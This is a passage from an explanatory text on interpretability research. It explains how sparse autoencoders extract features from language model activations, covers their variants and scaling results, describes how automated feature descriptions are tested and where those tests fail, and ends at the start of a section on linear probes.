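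This ruled out training models without superposition so that people could read the neurons directly, which Elhage and colleagues had suggested and which had seemed the cleanest remedy. Their main alternative was to take an ordinary model and find the directions that represent features after training. If the superposition hypothesis is right, most of those directions don't line up with any neuron. Examining neurons one at a time will then never find them, however good the descriptions get, so researchers need a separate method.

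Compressed sensing gives a mathematical reason to think such a method could work. It is often possible to recover a long list of numbers from a shorter one if most of the numbers in the long list are zero, although it is impossible in general. Someone who knows the five directions of the pentagon, and knows that concepts are rare, can conclude from an arrow along direction 2 that concept 2 is present. This will usually be correct, but occasionally concepts 1 and 3 will be present instead.

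With a real model the problem is harder, because researchers don't know the directions or even how many there are. They have to infer them from a very large sample of activations, a task called dictionary learning. Elhage and colleagues expected this to require factoring a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens. Even if superposition occurs, the result is useful only if two more hypotheses hold. Most concepts must be directions, and the sparsest description of an activation must also be the one that the model's later layers use. The second hypothesis seems riskier, since even in the pentagon the sparsest description is sometimes wrong. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary-learning methods and settled on a simpler one, the sparse autoencoder.

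## How a sparse autoencoder extracts features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds a language model's activations through one hidden layer, whose units are the candidate features. Extraction takes four steps:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and save the vector $h$ that it computes at one chosen place, such as the middle of the residual stream. Each token gives one vector.
2. Encode each vector as a much longer list of numbers, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W(h - b) + c)$. Each row of the matrix $W$ scores the activation for one feature. The constants in $c$ are usually negative, so a feature's value stays at zero unless its score is high enough.
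3. Decode the list into a reconstruction, $\hat{h} = b + Dz$. The columns of $D$ are the feature directions.
4. Adjust $W$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ a little to lower the loss, and repeat with new activations.

The loss, averaged over the activations, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - (b + Dz) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the squared size of the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, is the sum of all the feature values multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses.

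The reconstruction term stops the SAE from setting every feature to zero, and the sparsity penalty stops it from copying the input, which would reveal nothing new. For example, the layer that Bricken and colleagues studied has 512 neurons whose values are never negative, so an SAE with 4,096 features could reconstruct it perfectly by using 512 features to copy one neuron each and leaving the rest at zero. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tested whether the penalty matters. They gave a small model the sentence "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and replaced some of its features with those from a version that had another name in place of Bob. With SAEs trained with the penalty, they could shift the model's prediction towards the new name by replacing fewer features than with a standard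 statistical decomposition. An autoencoder trained without the penalty had no such advantage.

Suppose the SAE has learned the five directions of the pentagon from the previous section, and the activation is an arrow of length one along direction 2. Feature 2 at strength 1 rebuilds it exactly, and so do features 1 and 3 at strength 1.62 each. The penalty is $\lambda$ for using feature 2 alone and $3.24\lambda$ for using features 1 and 3, so training favours feature 2 alone. An encoder can compute this solution in one pass. If each row of $W$ is 1.45 times a feature's direction and each constant in $c$ is −0.45, feature 2 gets 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, its neighbours get 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, and the other two scores are negative and become zero.

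The cheapest explanation is still the wrong one when concepts 1 and 3 collide.

The SAE can also lower the penalty without making $z$ sparser, by halving every value in $z$ and doubling the length of every direction. Cunningham and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every direction at one. Templeton and colleagues multiplied each feature's value by the length of its direction before summing the values to get the penalty.

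More powerful algorithms than the encoder search for the best $z$ separately for each activation, often in many rounds. Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE partly because it can handle billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself can't access. The model's MLP layers read activations with a matrix and a simple function, much as the encoder does, so the two should be about equally good at recovering features. But the encoder doesn't always find the best $z$ for its own dictionary. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe attempts to close this gap, and point out that a better $z$ won't necessarily contain the features researchers want.

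The loss also doesn't depend on what the model does with the activation afterwards. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage because they could then use a feature's effects on later computation as an independent check.

Some features stop activating during training and then no longer learn. Bricken and colleagues periodically looked for these dead features and reset their encoder weights to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing poorly.

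### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty has a side effect even when the SAE has found exactly the right directions. Take a single feature whose true value on some token is $a$. The SAE chooses $z$ to minimise

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

The derivative is $-2(a - z) + \lambda$, which is zero at $z = a - \lambda/2$. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the SAE outputs 0.9. The loss is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19 at this output, compared with 0 + 0.2 = 0.20 at the true value.

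If the L1 penalty subtracts 0.1 from every feature's value, a feature at 0.3 drops to 0.2 and any feature below 0.1 drops to zero, so multiplying all the outputs by a constant afterwards can't restore the original values. Templeton and colleagues used an L1 penalty on Claude 3 Sonnet and believed that this shrinkage significantly harmed their sparse autoencoders, however much computing power they used.

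*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) measures shrinkage with a number $\gamma$, defined so that multiplying the reconstructions by $1/\gamma$ gives the best fit to the originals. An unbiased SAE has a $\gamma$ of 1, and the example above would have a $\gamma$ of 0.9. On a one-layer model, $\gamma$ was below 1 for ordinary SAEs and fell as $\lambda$ rose.

### Variants and the faults they repair

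Gated SAEs remove shrinkage by separating two tasks that the ordinary encoder performs together. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one path that decides which features are active and another that estimates how strong they are, with the sparsity penalty applied only to the first. With this separation, $\gamma$ was about 1 in the one-layer model.

A JumpReLU encoder gives each feature a learned threshold. Scores below the threshold become zero and scores above it stay the same, so with a threshold of 0.3, a score of 0.25 becomes 0 and a score of 0.9 stays at 0.9. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) also replaced the L1 penalty with a penalty on the number of active features, which is the quantity researchers care about. Ordinary gradient descent cannot minimise this number because a small change in a score usually leaves it the same, so they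 used an approximate gradient. On activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B, their SAEs had less reconstruction error at a given sparsity than gated and TopK SAEs. People and automated raters found the features no harder to interpret.

A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ highest encoder scores for each token and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need a sparsity penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI adopted this rule in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) because it sets the sparsity directly and leaves less to tune. But it allows the same number of features for every token, although a comma presumably needs fewer than a surname in a legal argument.

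BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ features per token across a batch, rather than exactly $k$ for each token. Suppose $k$ is 2 and the scores are 5, 4, 3 and 0.5 for one token and 2, 0.4 and 0.1 for another. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 0.4 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four highest scores overall, so the first token gets three features and the second gets one. After training, the SAE uses a fixed threshold instead. Otherwise, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, a token's features would depend on which other tokens were in the batch.

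*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK at the same average sparsity. It did not test whether people could interpret the features, but assumed they would be about as interpretable as TopK's. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that BatchTopK had mixed results against JumpReLU when compared on how much worse a model predicts text after the reconstruction replaces its activation.

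Nested dictionaries deal with a problem that gets worse as dictionaries grow: the sparsity objective can break a general feature into narrow ones or let a narrow feature take over part of a general one's work. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which takes its name from Russian dolls, trains dictionaries of increasing size inside one another. For sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the reconstruction part of the loss is

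$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert h - (b + D_{1:m_j} z_{1:m_j}) \rVert^2$$

where $D_{1:m_j}$ contains only the first $m_j$ directions. The earliest features have to rebuild the activation without help from the others, so training pushes them to stay general, while the later ones can add detail. Nested SAEs tend to be best or nearly best at tests such as removing one chosen concept, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). But a second training run may still learn different features.

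### Recovering a known dictionary

Most of these comparisons measure reconstruction and sparsity. Only artificial data with a known dictionary can show directly whether an SAE finds the right directions.

Lamsiyah and colleagues highlight one such experiment from a later version of the work in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025). The artificial activations had 42 dimensions, and each was a sum of features from a known set of 128. Half of the samples contained three features and half contained 20. A feature counted as recovered if some learned direction aligned with it at 0.9 or better, where 1 is a perfect match. TopK SAEs recovered 98.4% of the features with $K = 20$, but only 24.2% with $K = 30$ and 23.4% with $K = 50$.

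Each sample contained at most 20 features. When $K$ is larger than that, the SAE can probably reduce its error by using mixtures of true features, and the loss does not discourage this. By $K = 50$, the SAE has more active features than the data has dimensions, so it can reconstruct an activation accurately even from the wrong directions.

The competing method in that experiment, Group Bias Adaptation, depends instead on a guess about how often features are active. It adjusts each feature's constant until the feature is active at about a target frequency. Each true feature was present in about 9% of samples. The method recovered every feature when the range of target frequencies included 9%, but 3.9% of them when the range stopped at 1%.

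In another synthetic test, where every sample contained exactly three of 4,096 features, Chen and colleagues found that both methods recovered nearly all the features. The results show that recovery can depend heavily on a setting the researcher chooses in advance, not that TopK is bad or that its competitor is good. The right setting is known for artificial data, but nobody knows how many features a language model uses on a given token, or how often each one occurs, so $K = 20$ and $K = 50$ could both look reasonable.

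The scaling of the activations also affects which features an SAE learns. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) built artificial activations from 16 known directions in eight dimensions. They then stretched the data so that one axis grew 100 times as much as another, which changed the scaling but kept the information the same. In the squared loss, an error along the first axis then counts 10,000 times as much as an error along the second that was the same size before the stretch. SAEs trained on the stretched data learned directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.50 to the true ones, and undoing the stretch before training raised this to 0.84. But when the activations were simple sums of the true features in the stretched space, undoing the stretch lowered the similarity from 0.84 to 0.48.

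This makes it hard to say what a feature from a real model is. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. They took no position, but they found similar features in different models and thought this suggested that features exist beyond any one model.

### The first dictionaries for language models

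Two groups published SAEs for language models within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. Cunningham and colleagues mainly used the residual streams of two open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose activations have 512 and 1,024 numbers respectively. One of their features was active only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token. Other features covered the apostrophes in words such as "I'll" and "don't".

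They also compared SAEs with two older methods that need no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary next most, and so on. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one value doesn't help predict the others. In their standard forms, neither method can find more directions than an activation has dimensions, so they cannot separate more concepts than that. Most of their components are also nonzero on every token, so there is no short list of active ones to read.

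Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 features from each method using the GPT-4 procedure that Bills and colleagues had applied to neurons. On average, SAE features scored much higher than PCA components, random directions and single entries of the residual stream. In layer 4, however, they scored about the same as ICA features, and in the last layer they scored hardly better than the alternatives. SAEs might work less well in later layers. The scoring might also be responsible, since GPT-4 saw only the text that activated a feature, and features in later layers are often easier to explain by their effect on the output.

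Bricken and colleagues used a smaller model, a one-layer transformer, but far more data. They collected 8 billion activations from its MLP layer and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on them. More data made the features seem sharper and easier to interpret. Some features were active on Arabic script or on DNA sequences. Others helped the model predict which nouns follow "the" in a particular field, such as biology. These features are about as shallow as one would expect from a one-layer model, so the next question was whether a commercial model had more abstract ones.

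### Scaling up

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The larger dictionaries left more of their capacity unused: 2% of features were dead in the smallest, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest.

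A month later, Gao and colleagues reported training an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

Both teams found that the loss falls predictably as an SAE gets bigger, so they could use small runs to plan large ones. According to *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), Gao and colleagues' results also show that larger language models need more features to reach the same reconstruction error at the same sparsity.

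Templeton and colleagues also found that concepts mentioned more often in the training text were more likely to have their own feature. Common chemical elements nearly always had one, while rare elements did not, and the same was true of cities, animals and foods. A concept had a roughly even chance of having a dedicated feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. Finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore probably take about a billion live features.

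The computation needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues expected the data needed to grow in proportion to the number of features. If so, computation grows with the square of the dictionary size. Their largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so one with a billion would have about 80 times as many and take over 6,000 times as much computation to train, unless training becomes more efficient.

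Few research groups can afford even the existing training runs, so most use dictionaries trained by others. Gao and colleagues released SAEs for open models along with their code. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and later Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3, which also includes transcoders, networks that approximate what an MLP layer does. These collections save a great deal of money but limit what researchers can study. For example, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B in which SAEs were available for only five layers, while the competing methods could be applied to more.

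### What the dictionaries contained

The features in Claude 3 Sonnet were much more abstract than those in the tiny transformer. The best-known one is active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic could make the model claim to be the bridge by increasing the feature's activation. They had trained the SAE only on text, but the feature was also active on photographs of the bridge. They also gave the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and this feature had the highest average activation in each language.

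Another feature was active on mistakes in computer code. Templeton and colleagues first noticed it on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, then found it active on the same mistake in C and Scheme. It was inactive when they put "turn rihgt" into walking directions, so it was not a general typo detector. It was also active on division by zero and invalid function inputs, which are not spelling mistakes. When they turned the feature up on correct code, the model made up an error message.

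A third feature was active on the names of functions that add numbers. It was active on a function called "bar" when "bar" added two inputs, but not when it multiplied them. It was also active when "bar" called another function that did the adding. Matching words against a list could not produce this pattern, because the name is the same in each case.

Most of these features did not simply duplicate individual neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

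Templeton and colleagues also searched for features related to safety, usually with a few prompts on each topic. They found features for security holes in code, flattery, scam emails, biological weapons, secrecy, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. A feature for backdoors in software was also active on pictures of hidden cameras.

The "treacherous turn" feature is less alarming than its name suggests, since the text that activated it most included complaints about companies that change their behaviour once a takeover is complete. Claude was trained on many stories about betrayal, so it would be strange if it could not represent the idea. Templeton and colleagues wrote that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and that the existence of these features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. They thought it mattered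 more when the features become active, for instance whether one is active while the model advises a user. They showed that the features were plausibly useful for safety, but said explicitly that they had not shown any to be actually useful.

The researchers were similarly careful about interpreting the features that activated when they asked the model about itself. Questions such as "How do you feel?" activated features for ghosts and souls, for being trapped, and for artificial intelligence that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. One possible explanation is that the model uses a feature for emotions when it tells a user that it has no emotions.

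The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. Information can be present without its own feature, because several broader features can identify something together. For example, "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" are enough to identify New York City. The text used to train the dictionaries contained no conversations between a user and an assistant, which are the model's intended use.

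Templeton and colleagues' most basic problem was that they had no direct measure of success. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working, but found none satisfactory. Templeton and colleagues relied on the training loss because SAEs with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, but they had little confidence that it was the best guide. When they tried a different sparsity penalty to reduce shrinkage, their numerical measures improved but the features became harder to interpret, and they did not know why.

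## Describing features and testing the descriptions

Training a sparse autoencoder gives each feature a direction but no name. Nobody can name millions of features by hand, so researchers adapted the procedure that Bills and colleagues had used on neurons. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical version:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and collect up to 15 passages on which the feature is most active.
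2. Ask GPT-4o-mini for a short description of what activates the feature.
3. Assemble 100 test passages: 50 that activate the feature at various strengths and 50 random ones that do not.
4. Give a second GPT-4o-mini the description and each test passage, and ask whether the feature is active. The score is the share of correct answers.

In detection scoring, a model reads a feature's description and predicts which passages activate the feature. Bills and colleagues had earlier used simulation scoring, which correlates a model's predicted activations with the real ones token by token. Simulation is a stricter test because the model has to pick out the right tokens, but it takes more computation. Fuzzing is a compromise that takes less computation than simulation. The researcher marks some tokens in each passage and asks the model whether they fit the description.

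The strongest activations alone can be misleading, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the model that writes the descriptions up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range.

SAE features do well on these tests. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found them much more interpretable than neurons, even when all but the most active neurons were set to zero.

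### How a vague label can score 99%

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, treats a description as a classifier that predicts whether a feature is active. One of its examples is a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't".

Suppose we test three labels for this feature on 50 activating passages, half with "don't" and half with "won't". We first combine them with 50 random passages, one of which contains "stop". Then we replace the random passages with 50 near-misses, such as "bus stop" and "please stop".

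| Label | Accuracy with random passages | Accuracy with near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 99% | 50% |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 75% | 75% |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% |

The vague label looks nearly perfect when tested on random passages, and scores far better than the narrow one. But it does no better than chance on near-misses, because it predicts that the feature is active in every passage.

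The even split between active and inactive passages also makes the vague label look more accurate than it would on ordinary text. In the random test, the feature is active on 50 of the 51 passages that match the label. But suppose the feature is active on only one passage in 500 in ordinary text. About ten of the other 499 would also contain "stop", so the feature would be active on only about one in 11 of the passages that match the label.

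*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reports that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad. It also reports that this is easier to detect with sentences that don't activate the feature but are chosen for their similarity to those that do.

A label can also be accurate and still fit many other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 hand-labelled features. Among them, 101 had the label "plural nouns", and 82% shared their label with at least one other feature. These figures somewhat overstate the ambiguity, since the features came from two models and many layers, and a researcher normally knows which layer a feature is in. But ten features from a single component of one layer all had the label "she".

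McCann proposes testing each description against the features most similar to the one it describes. The scorer gets one passage that activates only the described feature and another that activates only a similar one, and has to say which fits the description better. If the description is "plural nouns" and it fits both features equally well, the scorer will be right about half the time.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests features on newly generated passages that are meant to activate them. Eight features had standard scores above 0.9 but never responded to the new passages. Three of these failures may be due to the passages, which began immediately with the relevant text. Other features had standard scores of 0.6 or less even though they responded to most of the new passages and seemed interpretable, so the standard score can be too low as well as too high.

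### What activates a feature and what it does

The apostrophe feature that Cunningham and colleagues found is active on apostrophes and makes "s" more likely as the next token. Lamsiyah and colleagues call a description of when a feature is active input-oriented, and a description of its effect output-oriented. Detection, fuzzing and simulation test only whether a description predicts when the feature is active, so a description can get a perfect score without covering the feature's effect.

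Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, estimate both from the weights alone. Leaving out a normalisation step, the two scores for feature $i$ and token $t$ are

$$\text{input score} = w_i \cdot E_t, \qquad \text{output score} = d_i \cdot U_t$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's row in the encoder and $d_i$ is its direction in the decoder. $E_t$ is the token's embedding, and $U_t$ is the vector that the model uses at the end to score it as the next token. A high input score means that the token should activate the feature, and a high output score means that the feature should make the token more likely. One feature in Gemma 2 9B had its highest output scores on words such as "freezer", "refrigeration" and "chilled".

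Liu and Deng counted a feature's output as coherent if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and in their vectors, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed. The exact share means little, since they set each threshold at the median for one chosen layer. But in 88% to 100% of comparisons, removing a coherent feature during a run changed the score of its top token more than removing an incoherent feature of matched size did.

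In Llama 3.1 8B, features with coherent input tokens were common in the early layers, and features with coherent output tokens were common in the late layers. This suggests that a description of what activates a late feature may leave out its most informative property. Features without coherent input or output tokens may still matter, for example by changing which earlier words the next attention layer takes information from.

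Descriptions of how a feature affects the model's output need a different test from descriptions of what activates it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced intervention scoring, which changes a feature's value and assesses how interpretable the effects are. This method could explain features that the activation-based scores missed.

### Labels that change with the text

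A description also depends on which texts the researcher searches for examples. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the final vector that BERT, an older language model from Google, computes for a sentence. Among questions from Quora, the ones with the highest values for entry 221 of this vector were about the meaning of songs. The sentences from Wikipedia with the highest values were about events on particular dates, and those from novels were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

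Bolukbasi and colleagues then showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how each set was chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single entries of the vector, 82% of the sets for random directions, and only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. On average, an entry had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

This is probably because BERT places similar sentences close together and each collection occupies its own region of the space. The sentences farthest along any direction are then often neighbours, so they resemble one another whether or not the model uses that direction. A theme in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents it.

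Extracted features are easier to check because they are inactive on most text, but their scores also depend on the collection. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, another open model, on web text, Wikipedia and computer code. They measured the consistency of the scores with the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between features}}{\text{variance between features} + \text{variance within features}}$$

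An ICC of 1 means each feature always gets the same score, and an ICC near 0 means a feature's score on one collection barely predicts its score on another. Across collections, the ICC for simulation was 0.03 in one model and 0.16 in the other. For detection, it was 0.15 and 0.41, respectively.

Some of this variation is expected, since little text on Wikipedia would activate a feature for Python code. But the scores also differed between the Pile and C4, two general collections of mostly web text.

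Even within one collection, drawing a different random sample of activating examples reduced the ICC to between −0.05 and 0.18 for simulation and detection. The ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as often as expected by chance. Rewording a description without changing its meaning had much less effect, with an ICC between 0.82 and 0.93. This suggests that these two scores depend on a description's meaning, but that a single test is far too noisy to pick out individual features, for example for steering.

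### High scores from random networks

Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps by randomising the image classifiers the maps were supposed to explain. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. Some of the random versions kept the trained token embeddings. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so even repeated words had nothing in common.

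They had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing. In many settings, descriptions of features from random models scored about as well as those from trained models, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

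A random network doesn't erase its input. If a token's vector is a sparse sum $Dz$, where $z$ is a list with few nonzero entries, then multiplying it by a random matrix $R$ gives

$$R(Dz) = (RD)z$$

The same short list $z$ now describes the result, with $RD$ as the new set of directions. An SAE could therefore still learn a feature for the word "stop", and "the word 'stop'" would be a correct description of it. Heap and colleagues used toy models to show that this is plausible, but did not establish how much of their result it explains.

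This result means that a good average score is not evidence that the SAE has found anything the model learned in training, though the descriptions may still be correct.

Heap and colleagues write that some features of trained models clearly reflect learned computation, and that averages hide this difference between trained and random models. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, whereas in the random models they mostly responded to only one or a few. The addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which depended on what a function did and not on its name, is one we would not expect from random weights.

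### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE rather than the language model. They mainly used the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 features. In one version, the decoder directions were random and fixed. In another, training could adjust each decoder direction but had to keep its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. In a third, the encoder directions were random and fixed, while the activation thresholds and the decoder were trained.

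With a BatchTopK SAE, descriptions of 200 randomly chosen features scored 0.90 on average after full training and 0.88 when the decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points. The constrained version also edited single facts about as well. With a JumpReLU SAE, the constrained version explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% after full training.

Calling that version "random" is misleading. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point. By comparison, two random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder could also train freely, and it matters most for the description score because it determines when a feature is active.

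The version with random encoder directions is a better test of the descriptions, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Training the encoder evidently makes features easier to describe. Still, 30% is a lot for features that respond to random directions. Annotators also found themes along random directions in BERT.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs. They recommend their partly random SAEs as baselines that any new design should clearly beat.

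### What the benchmarks can tell apart

A scorer could do well without using the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that in the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, inactive examples had 3.6 marked tokens on average and active ones had 1.9. A rule that only counted marked tokens, and was given how many the inactive examples had, was right 97% of the time on 500 GPT-2 features, compared with 84% for the language models that were given the descriptions.

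The language models apparently weren't exploiting the difference in marks, since the accuracy of the one original scorer still available barely changed when Chen removed it. In a separate simulation test on new passages, the scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the real activations when it had the right descriptions, and 0.01 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among the features. So a scorer can use a description, but a high score doesn't prove that it did. Chen recommends always reporting how well the best rule that doesn't use the description does on the same test.

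*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. Five runs of the benchmark's description test on one Gemma 2 SAE gave an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. By this estimate, two single runs must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.88 and 0.90 in the previous experiment is only slightly larger than this threshold, and it comes from different SAEs, so the comparison is rough.

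This stability is compatible with what van der Ben and colleagues found, because the SAEBench score is an average over many features, and an average can stay nearly constant while the ranking of individual features changes. On Pythia-160M, for example, average detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four text collections even though the rankings changed greatly.

A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked several of the other tests on artificial activations with known features, but could not do this for the description test because artificial activations have no text to describe.

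Two other tests in the set did badly. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features most relevant to one concept and checks whether this harms detectors for that concept more than detectors for related concepts. Spurious correlation removal tries to correct a biased detector by removing the features behind the bias. When the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer, so an SAE that had barely started training would score better than one trained for longer. Chanin recommends against using either test.

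The audit also compared four nested SAEs that differed in one setting, each trained three times. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish the four designs with any confidence. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, and none was the description score. A small improvement in the description score is therefore poor evidence that one of two similar SAEs has better features, though larger differences between designs are easier to detect.

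### What a convincing description has to pass

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a feature description as weak, moderate or stronger. Here are the three grades applied to the label "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'":

| Evidence | What it requires | For the "stop" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The label fits selected activating examples | The strongest examples all contain "don't stop" or "won't stop" |
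| Moderate | It predicts activation on unseen active and inactive text | It sorts new activating passages from random ones |
| Stronger | It survives near-misses and counterexamples, and distinguishes the feature from similar ones | The feature is inactive on "bus stop", and the label doesn't fit a neighbouring feature for "don't quit" |

Most published scores for feature descriptions provide moderate evidence at best, because the examples where the feature is inactive are chosen at random. The scores also test only claims about when a feature is active. To test a claim about a feature's effect on the output, researchers have to edit the feature and measure that effect. To support a claim that the model learned the feature in training, they need a comparison with a randomised model.

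The right counterexamples depend on the claim. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, a feature for a grammatical property should stay active when the words change but the grammar stays the same, while a feature for a particular word need not. Wording the label precisely also helps. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to screen features and their descriptions, and tells it to be wary of phrases such as "important words" and not to reward labels that give only the topic of the whole passage.

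In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied such tests to features that seemed to represent reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from other text. They inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the combination, this significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features.

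For features that passed, a language model tried to write two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that sounded like reasoning but contained none, such as a chatty complaint about a noisy coffee machine. The second was real reasoning, reworded without changing its meaning. None of the features examined both stayed inactive on the first kind and stayed active on the second.

Ma and colleagues suggest that sparsity may favour such features. If a model spreads its representation of reasoning over many directions, the value along each one is small, and a sparsity penalty sets small values to zero. A word like "wait" that recurs throughout reasoning text can have one large value, which the penalty leaves nonzero. They show this only in a simplified model. Their definition of a reasoning feature is also deliberately strict, and a feature that fails it may still detect reasoning text fairly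 well. A more accurate label for many of these features would be "words that are common in reasoning text".

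## Detecting a known concept: probes compared with extracted features

Someone who already knows which concept to look for doesn't need a dictionary of features. They can train a probe on labelled examples, as in the earlier Texas example. The label is 1 if the concept is present in a text and 0 if it isn't. The activation $h$ often comes from the last token, because by then the model has read the whole text. The most common probe is logistic regression, which turns the activation into a probability:

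$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Training adjusts only the direction $w$ and the constant $b$, and leaves the language model unchanged. Suppose training a probe for French gives $w$ = (1.8, 2.4, 0), which is three times the French direction from the first section, and $b$ = −3. The activation (2, 1, −1) then gets a score of 6 − 3 = 3 and a probability of 0.95, and (4, −3, 5) gets a score of 0 − 3 = −3 and a probability of 0.05. The loss is $-\ln p$ for a text with label 1 and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a text with label 0. For each of these two examples, the loss is about 0.05 if the probe is right and about 3 if it is wrong.

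The researcher then measures accuracy on held-out texts, which were not used to train the probe. This accuracy means little unless we know how well guessing would do. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained probes on BERT that were 92.3% accurate at labelling parts of speech and 93.5% accurate at labelling names of people, places and so on. Always guessing the most common label would be right 31.8% of the time in the first task and 86.1% in the second, so the first probe improves on guessing by much more. Many studies instead report the AUC, which is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random text with the concept than to a random text without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

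### Did the probe do the work?

A probe that scores well on held-out data may have computed the label itself rather than read it from the activations, as in Olah's dog-head example. If an activation only identifies the current word, a probe can memorise each word's usual part of speech.

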